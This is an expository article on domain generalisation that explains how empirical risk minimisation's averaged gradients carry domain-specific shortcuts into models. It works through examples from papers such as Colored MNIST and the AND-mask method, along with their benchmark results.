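# Domain generalisation under empirical risk minimisation: how averaged gradients keep domain-specific shortcuts, and what is done about it

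## Training on several domains and testing on a new one

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a new source. A tumour detector might train on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then be used at another. An animal classifier might train on photographs from existing wildlife cameras and then run on cameras at new sites. Each source has its own data distribution and is called a domain, or in some papers an "environment". The domains in the training data are the source domains, and a domain that appears only at test time is an unseen domain.

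Domain generalisation allows no data from the unseen domain during training, not even unlabelled data, whereas unsupervised domain adaptation allows unlabelled examples from it. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a domain generalisation method therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the source domains and the unseen one. Methods differ in what they assume, and no one can test the assumption before the new data arrive.

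The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all the training data. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is on one example. Neural networks are trained towards this minimum by gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and each update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

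The usual example of what can go wrong is a network trained to tell cows from camels. In the version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. A network can reduce its training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The green background is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in some or all source domains but whose link to the label changes in other domains. Many papers call it a spurious feature. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, whose link to the label is the same in every domain under consideration.

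Keeping domains separate can help to distinguish shortcuts from features that hold across domains. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in another. The difference suggests that the background is unreliable. If the two sets are the same size and are shuffled together, that difference is lost, leaving one collection in which 85% of cows stand on grass. Training on this collection does not discourage a network from using the grass to recognise cows.

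### What a new location costs

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave an early measurement of the harm, using images from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. Beery and colleagues kept to one region so that the animals and plants would stay much the same while the background changed between locations.

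Most of the pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations formed the training set (13,553 images), and pictures taken on odd days at the same ten formed the test set for seen locations. Nine other locations, unseen in training, made up the second test set, and the last location served for validation. The network was Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. On whole images containing an animal, it misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from seen locations and 41.04% of those from unseen locations.

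Beery and colleagues also trained and tested on crops that contained the animal and little else. Errors fell to 8.14% at seen locations and 19.56% at unseen ones, which halved the gap between them from 22 percentage points to 11. This fits the idea that the network had been relying on the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at unseen locations. Crops keep a little of the background, and the light, viewing angle and camera model also change from site to site. The experiment therefore measures the overall effect of a new location, and background cues probably account for a large part of it. More training images from the same locations barely helped. Accuracy on crops from unseen locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

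Another possible explanation is that the nine unseen locations were harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) warn in *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world datasets, that comparing results on two different test sets mixes up the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the images. This explanation is less likely for the camera traps, because the locations were chosen at random and the two test sets have a similar mix of species, but nineteen locations is a small sample.

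Koh and colleagues could run a cleaner comparison on some of their data. One task is to find wheat heads in overhead photographs, with training images from some countries and test images from others. A model scored 63.3% on the test set when its training mixture included images from the test countries, and 49.6% when it didn't. The test images were therefore not too hard for the model, so most of the 14-point drop must come from the change of country. On a camera-trap dataset with 323 cameras, much larger than the one from 2018, macro F1 (which counts rare species as heavily as common ones) fell from 47.0 on cameras in the training set to 31.0 on new ones. Koh and colleagues picked datasets that showed large drops, and they list others where a real shift did little harm, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a new domain causes trouble.

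### The update rule

Take n source domains. Write θ for the parameters of the model and Lᵢ(θ) for the average loss on domain i. The gradient of that loss, ∇Lᵢ(θ), is the domain gradient: the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the loss on domain i rise fastest. With learning rate γ, the ERM update that Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023), in *PGrad*, write down is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (γ/n) · [∇L₁(θₜ) + … + ∇Lₙ(θₜ)].

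The model follows the mean of the domain gradients. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, this averaged gradient is also the gradient of the average loss:

(1/n) · [∇L₁(θ) + … + ∇Lₙ(θ)] = ∇ { (1/n) · [L₁(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ)] }.

Much of the later argument depends on this identity. Under ERM, plain gradient steps on the average loss average the domain gradients, even if the code never computes them separately. Real training runs use small random batches instead of the full data. The identity then holds for each batch, and each step follows a noisy estimate of the averaged gradient.

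The formula weights every domain equally, but not all ERM does. If one hospital supplies 9,000 slides and another 1,000, and a program shuffles all 10,000 together, it minimises 0.9·L₁ + 0.1·L₂. Pooling by example weights each domain by its share of the data, so a shortcut in the largest hospital's slides influences the model more than the same shortcut in a small hospital's. Weighting the domains equally removes this effect of dataset size.

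Both versions are called ERM. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, uses one small batch from each source domain in every update, which weights the domains equally if the batches are the same size. Koh and colleagues train their ERM models without domain labels, which is pooling by example. The identity holds in either case, with a weighted mean on both sides instead of a plain one. But a result about ERM from one suite may not carry over to the other when the domains differ a lot in size.

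### Datasets and the test protocol

Most of the evidence comes from a few image collections. The first six below are part of DomainBed. In its seventh, Rotated MNIST, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. WILDS is a separate suite.

- Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues constructed, asks whether a handwritten digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random and a red or green colour that matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain.
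- PACS has 9,991 images in 7 classes, and its four domains are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches.
- VLCS has 10,729 photographs in 5 classes, and its domains are four older photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007).
- OfficeHome has 15,588 images in 65 classes, as art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs.
- TerraIncognita is a cut of the camera-trap data with four locations as domains, 24,788 images and 10 classes.
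- DomainNet is the largest of the six, with 586,575 images in 345 classes across clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches.
- WILDS brings together ten datasets from applications such as tumour detection, wildlife monitoring and code completion, with domains such as hospitals, cameras, countries and software repositories.

Only Colored MNIST has a shortcut that its designers added deliberately and can therefore describe exactly. In the photographic and drawn collections, any shortcuts come from whatever the images happened to contain. The camera-trap data are still in use as one of the two test beds for *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising wildlife across geographical regions.

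DomainBed holds out one domain at a time for testing. On PACS, for instance, a model trains on art, cartoons and photographs and is tested on sketches. Three more runs each hold out one of the other styles, and the score for the dataset is the mean of the four results. WILDS instead fixes the split in advance. In its camera-trap data, the training, validation and test pictures come from different sets of cameras.

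Researchers also have to choose the learning rate, the other hyperparameters (settings that training itself does not adjust) and the checkpoint at which to stop. In ordinary supervised learning, they make these choices using a validation set from the test distribution. Here they cannot, because they are not allowed to use data from the unseen domain. They commonly use training-domain validation instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set aside 20% of the data in each source domain, pool these held-out parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.

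Training-domain validation relies on the unseen domain resembling the source domains. The held-out cow images show the same pastures as the training images, so a model that relies on the grass also scores well in validation. One alternative is to hold out each source domain in turn for validation, much as the final test does. Another is to choose hyperparameters on the test domain itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection. They report oracle results as a rough guide to how much a better selection method might help, but not as valid benchmark scores. If a method and ERM were tuned in different ways, the method's reported advantage may come only from the tuning.

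### The charge against averaging

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* that averaging gradients across examples is "akin to a logical OR" of patterns. A pattern enters the update if it lowers the loss in any one domain, whereas a logical AND would admit only patterns that help in all of them. They argue that the result can be a "patchwork" model that combines a different trick for each domain.

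Parascandolo and colleagues give the example of two second-hand chess puzzle books. Previous owners have marked the right moves with red arrows in one and written the solutions by hand in the other. A reader can do well on both by following the arrows and reading the handwriting, without learning any chess, but will then be stuck on a third, unmarked book. A reader who had only the first book would not have learned to read the handwriting. Parascandolo and colleagues hypothesise that such patchwork solutions fail on new domains, and they propose masking the parts of the gradient on which domains disagree.

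Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint. They say an ERM step "may introduce and preserve domain-specific noise", and give the example of a training domain in which cows always stand in pastures and camels always in deserts. This tentative claim motivates their method, which looks for the main directions in which the parameters move as the model trains on one domain after another. It is not a measurement of how much noise an average lets through.

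Researchers hold three competing positions on this. Parascandolo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues blame the way training combines the domain gradients, and look for a way of combining them that leaves out the shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the averaged objective itself, because a model that uses the background can have a lower average loss. They want an objective that rewards a predictor for being optimal in every source domain at once. The third position is that ERM is adequate once the features, data and tuning are right. The best-known evidence for this is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that none of eight rival methods beat a carefully tuned ERM by more than one point of average accuracy on DomainBed.

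The first two positions overlap. The averaged gradient is the gradient of the average loss, so a new rule for combining gradients generally stops descending the average loss and changes the training objective, even if nobody writes down a new one. Both positions also assume that patterns shared by the source domains will hold in the next domain. That assumption could fail if, for example, cows stand on grass in the photographs from every source country but not in those from the new one. The case for ERM is also incomplete, because a tie with other methods on a benchmark is little evidence about shortcuts unless the benchmark contains some.

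## How averaging carries a domain's shortcut into the model

The effect of averaging on a shortcut depends on how the shortcut varies across source domains. A one-domain cue appears in only one source domain, like the red arrows in one of the chess books. A varying-strength cue predicts the same label in every source domain but more strongly in some, like the grass that was more common behind cows in one country than in another. A reversing cue predicts opposite labels in different source domains, for example if cows stand on grass and camels on sand in one country, and the other way round in another.

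### A cue found in only one domain

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Every input has four features, f1 to f4, which are either 0 or 1, and the label is also 0 or 1. There are two source domains and one unseen domain, and each contains three types of input:

- 50% of the inputs have none of the features, and their label is always 0.
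- 40% have the label 1, and their features differ between domains.
- 10% have f1 and nothing else. Of these, 30% have the label 1 and 70% have the label 0.

Shi and colleagues show the middle group's features in a diagram, and the accuracies they report are consistent with these inputs having f1 and f2 in the first source domain, f1 and f3 in the second, and f1 and f4 in the unseen one. Predicting from f1 alone is then right 93% of the time in every domain, while predicting from f2 alone is right 97% of the time in the first domain and 57% elsewhere. So f1 is the invariant feature, and f2 and f3 are each more accurate than f1 only in their own source domain.

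The model is a logistic regression, as *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reuses the example, makes explicit. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts this score into a probability that the label is 1. For a single input, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to a weight is

(predicted probability − label) × feature.

If all the weights and the bias start at zero, every predicted probability is 0.5. In the first source domain, the 40% of inputs with f1 and f2 contribute 0.4 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.20 to the gradient for each of those two features. The inputs with f1 alone have an average label of 0.3, so they add 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.02 for f1. The second domain gives the same numbers with f3 in place of f2. For the weights on (f1, f2, f3), the gradients are:

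- first source domain: (−0.18, −0.20, 0)
- second source domain: (−0.18, 0, −0.20)
- average: (−0.18, −0.10, −0.10)

A negative gradient means that raising the weight lowers the loss, so the first step raises all three weights. Averaging halves the gradient for each private cue but does not cancel it, because the cue is always 0 in the other domain and its gradient there is exactly zero.

Halving does help at first. Within each domain the private cue has a larger gradient than f1 (0.20 against 0.18), but averaging reduces the private cue's gradient to 0.10 and leaves f1's at 0.18. After one step with learning rate γ, the weight on f1 is 0.18γ and the bias is −0.07γ. An input with f1 alone then scores +0.11γ, as does an input with f1 and f4. The model labels both 1, so it follows the f1 rule and is right 93% of the time in all three domains, including the unseen one.

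Training doesn't stop there, because the f1 rule mislabels seven in ten inputs that have only f1. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each kind of input equals the proportion of 1s among those inputs. This proportion is 0 for inputs with no features, 1 for inputs with f1 and a private cue, and 0.3 for inputs with f1 alone. A linear model can approach all three values at once. The bias becomes more and more negative, the weight on f1 grows until f1-only inputs score about −0.85 (log(0.3/0.7)), and the weights on f2 and f3 keep growing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score for f1 alone becomes negative after several hundred steps. From then on, the model predicts 1 only if the input has f2 or f3, which is the "logical OR" that Parascandolo and colleagues describe.

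The accuracies follow from counting the correct answers in every 100 inputs:

| Inputs | f1 rule, any domain | "f2 or f3", source domains | "f2 or f3", unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with no features | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 with f1 and a private cue | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 with f1 alone | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Total correct | 93 | 97 | 57 |

The private cue in the unseen domain is f4, which was always 0 in training, so its weight stayed at zero. The model therefore gives the forty inputs with both f1 and f4 a probability of 0.3, the same as inputs with f1 alone, and misclassifies all forty.

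Averaging thus slows the growth of the private cues without changing where training ends. The "f2 or f3" model has the lowest possible loss on each source domain as well as on the average, so no other model can have a lower loss on them. Stopping early would have kept the 93% accuracy on the unseen domain, but training-domain validation would select a later model, because accuracy on held-out source data rises from 93% to 97% as training continues.

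The weights Shi and colleagues print for this example don't match their accuracies. The ERM model has weights of 2.8, 3.3 and 3.3 on f1, f2 and f3 and a bias of −2.7, and *Fishr* has the same figures. An input with f1 alone would therefore have a score of +0.1. With the usual cut-off at zero, the model would label it 1 and reach 93% accuracy in every domain. Rounding could lower the score to zero but not below it. A cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the accuracies of 97% and 57%, but with that cut-off the model trained with Fish, the method Shi and colleagues propose, would label every input 0, contradicting its printed result. The accuracies agree with the count above, so the mismatch probably comes from an error in the printed weights or an unstated detail of how the model turns scores into labels.

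### A cue that is stronger in some domains

In Colored MNIST, the colour of the digit matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two source domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain. The shape of the digit matches the label 75% of the time in all three domains, because some labels are flipped.

If colour, shape and label are each coded as +1 or −1, and a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, the first gradient step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the share of examples in which the feature matches the label, minus the share in which it doesn't. For colour, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in one source domain and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the other, so the average is 0.7. For shape, it is 0.5 in both. The first step therefore increases the weight on colour, the shortcut, more than the weight on shape, the invariant feature. The difference for colour is positive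 in both source domains but −0.8 in the test domain.

Training to convergence doesn't help here either. Across the two source domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, giving log-odds of 1.73 (the logarithm of 0.85/0.15), while shape is correct 75% of the time, giving log-odds of 1.10. The model with the lowest average loss therefore predicts the label that colour indicates when the two disagree. Its predictions are the same as those of a model that uses only colour, so it would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test.

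Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small neural network on this task ten times with ERM. Its average accuracy was 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the test domain, so it relied mostly on colour. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed about 85% accuracy on the source domains, so the network had probably also memorised some individual images. The same kind of network trained by ERM on grey images reached 73.5% on the source domains and 73.0% on the test domain, close to the ceiling of 75%. ERM can therefore learn the shape well when colour is not available.

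Giving the source domains different weights would not solve the problem, because any weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6 is at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for shape. Concentrating on the worst source domain fails too, since colour is right 80% of the time even there. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, a model that minimises the largest loss among the source domains is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of their losses.

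*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a regression problem in which X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a copy of Y with a little noise added. X₁ and the noise added to it to produce Y each have a variance of 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other. The best least-squares fit gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 and X₁ a weight of 0.09 in the first domain, and 0.95 and 0.05 in the second. Fitting any mixture of the two domains also gives X₂ a large weight. The predictions are therefore useless in a new domain where X₂ is a million regardless of Y.

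Methods that don't use gradient descent can also keep a shortcut. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) analyses Fisher's linear discriminant, which calculates its weights directly from the averages and variances of the two classes. It proves that the weights on the invariant and spurious features have the same sign whenever a parameter δ is below one half. The weight on the spurious feature contains the factor 1 − 2δ, which is the average value of a ±1 cue that is wrong a fraction δ of the time. The discriminant therefore uses a cue if it is right more often than wrong in the pooled data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes ERM similarly, saying that minimising the average error leads a model to use any feature that is informative on average.

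Following colour is often the right choice. In a new domain where colour matched the label 85% of the time, a model that followed colour would be ten percentage points more accurate than one that used only shape. The shape-only model is more accurate only where colour matches the label less than 75% of the time, and the two source domains don't show whether the next domain will be like that.

### A cue that reverses

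Suppose that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source domain and 20% in the other. The pulls are +0.6 and −0.6, so they cancel. In a linear model they keep cancelling throughout training if the domains count equally and colour is unrelated to shape among examples with the same label. Colour then carries no information about the label in the combined data, and the model with the lowest average loss gives it zero weight.

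The pull towards colour depends on how the domains are weighted. If training pools the examples instead of weighting the domains equally, and nine in ten examples come from the first domain, the pull is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is almost as strong as the 0.5 for shape in Colored MNIST, even though the correlation between colour and label is reversed in one of the two domains.

A neural network can also avoid the cancellation if it can tell which domain an image comes from, perhaps by the tint of a particular camera. It can then learn to follow colour in one domain and do the opposite in the other. In the ±1 coding, this means multiplying colour by a domain indicator. The product matches the label 80% of the time in both domains, so its pull is +0.6 in each and does not cancel. A linear model given only colour and domain as separate inputs can't form this product. A network can build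 it in its hidden layers, although this is usually slower than learning a feature directly linked to the label. In a new domain, the indicator has no correct value, so the network may follow colour or reverse it depending on which training camera the new one resembles.

Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, give a related example in which a flexible model uses information about the domain. Their inputs are points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate separates the two classes, centred at −2.5 and +2.5. The vertical coordinate separates the two source domains, also centred at −2.5 and +2.5, and carries no information about the class. In the unseen domain, the classes keep their horizontal positions, but the points lie much lower, around −7.5. Ballas and Diou trained a logistic regression on polynomials of the coordinates up to the fourth degree.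 In the ERM run they show, the boundary between the classes depends on both coordinates and fails in the unseen domain.

Ballas and Diou attribute the failure to a poor local minimum. That can't be quite right, since the logistic loss of such a model is convex in its coefficients and has no separate poor minima. More likely, many boundaries fit these well-separated source points almost equally well, and the starting values affected which one training reached. The example has no reversing cue and shows a single ERM run, so it doesn't measure how often networks exploit such cues. It shows that ERM puts little pressure on a flexible model to ignore the domain when doing so would hardly improve the training loss.

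### Why training favours an easy shortcut

In both Shi and colleagues' example and Colored MNIST, the shortcut contains information about the label that the invariant feature lacks. A model that ignored the shortcut would have a higher average loss, however long it trained. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) distinguishes such problems from those in which the invariant features completely determine the label. Telling cows from camels is closer to the second kind, since an animal's shape is enough to identify it. A model could reach the lowest loss on that problem without using the background, so any reliance on grass must come from how training proceeds.

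Models learn shortcuts partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, which is known as simplicity bias. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds an artificial cow-and-camel problem that exaggerates the difference in ease by making the numbers for the background 100 times larger than those for the animal. In gradient descent, a feature that is 100 times larger gives its weight a gradient 100 times larger, so the weight moves 100 times further in one step. Each unit of weight also changes the score 100 times as much. Suppose the shape always matches the animal but the background matches it in only 90% of pictures. At the first step, the background still changes the score about 8,000 times as much as the shape does.

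Real images don't have such a convenient ratio, but a large patch of green is probably easier for a network to detect than the outline of an animal. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that ease of detection also matters when a network has more parameters than training examples, so many different solutions fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent tends to find a solution with small weights, and a feature that is easy to read off the input needs only small weights. In their example, predicting the label from its cause takes coefficients of about a million, while predicting it from the shortcut takes coefficients of about a millionth.

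Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that the shortcut fits contribute little to the gradient. Researchers call this gradient starvation, a term that *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) traces to 2021 work by Pezeshki and colleagues. The logistic gradient weights each example by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so an example that the model labels correctly with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 before training.

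This is enough to work out how much signal is left for the shape of the animal. Suppose that the background matches the animal in a proportion p of the pictures, that shape always does, and that both have the same scale in the ±1 coding. At the start, the pull towards shape is 0.5. A model that has learned to use the background as well as it can, and nothing else, predicts with confidence p. The matching pictures each contribute 1 − p and the others each contribute p, so the pull towards shape is

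p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the pull towards shape has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. With p = 0.99 it is 0.02, and if the background matches in every picture it tends to zero. Half of what remains comes from the few pictures where the background does not match, such as cows on a beach.

A network can fit those few pictures by learning the shape of a cow or by memorising them. *Understanding Domain Generalization* analyses ERM in this situation. It assumes that training first reaches a solution with small weights that uses only the spurious features, and that the network then either memorises the remaining examples or gradually learns the invariant features. The paper supports this assumption with earlier experiments, but does not prove that networks always learn the shortcut first.

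Parascandolo and colleagues attribute shortcut learning partly to gradient averaging. A step along the averaged gradient reduces the average loss fastest, whether the reduction comes from one domain or all of them. If training has already reached a low loss through shortcuts, it stops before the model learns the invariant feature. They suggest that starting from features learned on a large dataset can change the rate of learning, because strong features are then already available.

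Starvation can also work against a shortcut. If the invariant feature is easier to learn and fits the training data by itself, the shortcut receives little signal. The order of learning therefore matters most when either feature could fit the training data alone. Ballas and Diou (2025) argue that the first iterations play a key role in generalisation, and their method alters the parameters during that phase to search for a point where the domain gradients agree. Timing does not explain all reliance on shortcuts, however, because the 2026 result on Fisher's discriminant shows that it uses the spurious feature even though it has no early training phase.

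### Adding more domains

With n equally weighted source domains, averaging divides the gradient of a one-domain cue by n, while a feature that all the domains share keeps its full gradient. If Shi and colleagues' linear example had ten source domains, each with a private cue, the initial gradient magnitude would be 0.02 for every private cue and 0.18 for f1. The model would take longer to learn the private cues but would still end up using them, since they would still be the only way to get the f1-only inputs right. More domains could make a lasting difference if the shared feature determined the label completely, because the model could then fit the data with that feature before the weights on the private cues had grown much.

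Shi and colleagues' CDSprites-N dataset tests that case. The task is to tell squares from ovals in images of simple shapes. The N source domains contain the same set of shapes, but each domain has two colours of its own, one for squares and one for ovals. In one domain, for example, squares might be pink and ovals purple. A model can label every training image correctly by recognising the shape, or by memorising which shape goes with each of the 2N colours. In the test set, each shape gets a colour drawn at random from the same 2N, so a model that relies on colour is right about half the time.

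The experiment compared different methods for training the same network on 5 to 50 domains, with results averaged over five runs. Every method reached 100% training accuracy for every number of domains. On the test set, ERM stayed close to chance until there were about 20 domains, and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish, which uses the domains separately, was above 90% with 10 or more domains and near 100% with 20 or more.

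Dilution fits this pattern. With 20 domains, each colour appears in about one training image in 40, and with 40 domains, in about one in 80, while shape is informative in every image. ERM was still near chance at around 20 domains, which suggests that colour was far easier than shape for this network to learn. But adding domains also gives the network more colours to memorise, which is the explanation Shi and colleagues give, and some of those colours may look alike but belong to different shapes. It also enlarges the training set, although only with recoloured copies of the same shapes. The results don't separate these effects, and the threshold of 40 domains applies to this network and these colours. With a subtler shortcut, or a shape that is easier to recognise, ERM might need far fewer domains.

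Shi and colleagues also checked whether Fish needs to know which domain each image comes from. With ten domains, it scored 100% on the test set when images were grouped by domain and 50% when they were grouped at random. Random groups all contain roughly the same mixture of colours, so their gradients differ from the averaged gradient only by chance. Both groupings used the same images and update procedure, so the gain from grouping by domain must have come from the differences between the domain gradients, which ERM averages away.

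## Fixing the update by masking what domains disagree on

One way to stop averaging from letting cues specific to one domain into the model is to change the rule for combining gradients, while keeping the data and the network the same. Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR, because a sum of positive numbers is large if any of its terms is large. They want a rule that acts as a logical AND, so they look for one that works like a product, which is small if any of its factors is close to zero.

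The way training combines gradients matters so much because it computes each example's gradient separately, and every pattern in a single example appears relevant to the label. Evidence that a pattern fails elsewhere can therefore affect an update only when training combines the gradients, and averaging discards much of that evidence.

### Solutions that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued that good explanations are hard to vary. Parascandolo and colleagues turn this principle into a score for a trained model. Let θ* be the parameters that training has reached, and let Nᵢ be the connected region around θ* in which the loss on domain i stays within a small amount ε of its value at θ*. Data from domain i can hardly distinguish between the models in this region. The inconsistency score is the largest difference that appears when a second domain evaluates them:

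I(θ*) = max |Lⱼ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ)|, over all pairs of domains i and j and all θ in Nᵢ.

A low score means that any parameter change that is harmless in one domain is also harmless in the others. The invariant learning consistency of a training algorithm is minus the average score of the solutions it reaches from random starting points.

Their example of a bad score is a network with two hidden units that fits a two-step staircase. One domain contains inputs from 0 to 0.5 and the other contains inputs from 0.5 to 1. Changing one output weight from 1 to −0.5 barely affects the predictions in the first domain but lowers the top step from 2 to 0.5 in the second. The solution is a patchwork because the second domain alone determines that weight, yet the network fits the staircase well in both domains. The score therefore also penalises correct knowledge that the network can learn from only one domain,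 such as the appearance of an animal that lives near only one of the cameras.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, connects the score to training. It describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around a minimum. If the Hessian is diagonal, each parameter has its own curvature h, and moving that parameter a distance x from a minimum raises the loss by about ½hx².

Suppose that two domains share a minimum with zero loss, and that their Hessians have the diagonals (0.05, 1) in domain A and (1, 0.05) in domain B. Moving the first parameter away from the minimum then raises the loss on B 20 times as much as the loss on A. The arithmetic mean of the two Hessians hides this difference, because it gives both parameters a curvature of 0.525, just as it would if both domains had that curvature. The geometric mean is √(0.05 × 1) = 0.22 for each parameter. The two means are equal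 only when the domains have the same curvature, so the gap between them measures disagreement.

Parascandolo and colleagues compare the determinants of the two mean Hessians, which for diagonal matrices are the products of the diagonal entries. Here they are 0.276 and 0.05, a ratio of 5.5. They prove that the inconsistency score is at most a constant times ε times the square of this ratio. (They give the constant as 2, but the steps of their proof lead to 4.)

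With a small learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.525η if it uses the arithmetic mean of the domains' curvatures, and by 1 − 0.22η if it uses the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore slows learning in directions where the domains have different curvatures. Using it doesn't require computing a Hessian. When the Hessians are diagonal, taking the geometric mean of the domain gradients component by component gives the same update.

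### The AND-mask

A geometric mean of gradients is awkward in practice. It has no meaning when the signs differ, and a single zero in one domain stops all learning in that direction. Many networks also train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each component by its recent size, which would undo most of the change in magnitude. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary averaged gradient and decide, for each component, whether to use it at all. With n domains, the AND-mask for parameter k is

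mₖ = 1 if |sign(g₁ₖ) + … + sign(gₙₖ)| ≥ τn, and 0 otherwise,

where gᵢₖ is the component of domain i's gradient for that parameter. The update multiplies the averaged gradient by the mask. A threshold τ of 0 gives plain averaging, and a threshold of 1 demands the same sign in every domain. With 16 domains and τ = 0.5, at least 12 must agree if none of the components is zero.

In Shi and colleagues' linear example, the two domain gradients for the weights on f1, f2 and f3 were (−0.18, −0.20, 0) and (−0.18, 0, −0.20). Because the sign of zero is zero, the signs average −1 for f1 and −0.5 for f2 and f3. A threshold above 0.5 on the size of this average therefore blocks f2 and f3 and keeps f1. f2 and f3 each continue to have zero gradient in one domain, so the mask blocks them at every later step too. The model therefore keeps using only f1 and gets 93% accuracy on the unseen domain, compared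 with 57% for fully trained ERM.

In real networks, a cue that is irrelevant in some domain is more likely to give a small gradient of random sign there than a gradient of exactly zero. Parascandolo and colleagues analyse the extreme case where every domain gradient consists of independent random numbers with mean zero, so there is nothing to learn. Averaging over n domains reduces the expected squared length of the update in proportion to 1/n. If the mask requires a fixed share of the signs, more than half, to agree, the expected squared length shrinks exponentially with n, roughly as 1/cⁿ, where c is between 1 and 2 and depends on the threshold. When all signs must match, a random component passes with probability 2/2ⁿ. This is 1 in 512 with ten domains but 1 in 4 with three, so the mask gives weak protection when there are few domains.

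A second result is that, with a small enough learning rate, masked gradient descent eventually reaches points where the masked gradient is close to zero. This guarantee is limited because the masked gradient is also zero wherever the mask blocks every component, even if the loss there is high.

### Experiments with the AND-mask

Parascandolo and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the invariant feature is much harder to learn than the shortcuts. Each input has two coordinates that place it on one of two intertwined spirals, and the spiral determines the label. Another 32 coordinates hold a shortcut, a random vector for one class and its negative for the other. Each of the 32 training domains has 1,280 examples and its own random vector. One linear rule can fit all 32 shortcuts, since there are as many coordinates as vectors. In the test data the shortcut coordinates are random, so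 a model that relies on them does no better than chance.

The AND-mask was the only method in their comparison to reach perfect test accuracy. Networks with standard regularisers, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, stayed near chance. So did domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that do not reveal the domain, because the network can achieve this with the shortcuts alone. When the number of domains was varied in a further test, plain training did not learn the spirals until there were 1,024 domains.

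"Learning explanations that are hard to vary" also tests what the mask removes, which is possible because the shortcuts in its data were designed. Shuffling the shortcut coordinates among the examples isolates the gradient due to the spirals, and shuffling the spiral coordinates isolates the gradient due to the shortcuts. In an untrained network with 16 domains, the correlation between the ordinary averaged gradient and the spiral gradient was about 0.4. Raising the threshold τ suppressed the shortcut signal, and near τ = 1 most of the remaining components carried signal from the spirals. This is direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least at the start of training and on data that fit its assumptions.

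A later comparison weakens the claim that ordinary training cannot solve the task. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a version with 16 domains, ERM reached 94.2% with hyperparameters chosen on the test domain, but only 45.8% with hyperparameters chosen on the training domains. The AND-mask scored 97.3% and 88.0% respectively. ERM can therefore learn the spirals with suitable settings, but validation on the training domains does not identify those settings. Much of the mask's advantage on this task is that a model chosen using only the training domains is usually good.

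The second group of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Parascandolo and colleagues gave the training images random labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. They treated each image as its own domain and trained in batches of 80. A standard network memorised the labels, but masking with even a low threshold quickly prevented this. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned and generalised. When they randomised only a quarter of the labels, the unmasked network memorised the wrong ones, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The masked network, with τ = 0.2, improved slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled images it agreed with the wrong label less often than chance, because it was predicting the right one.

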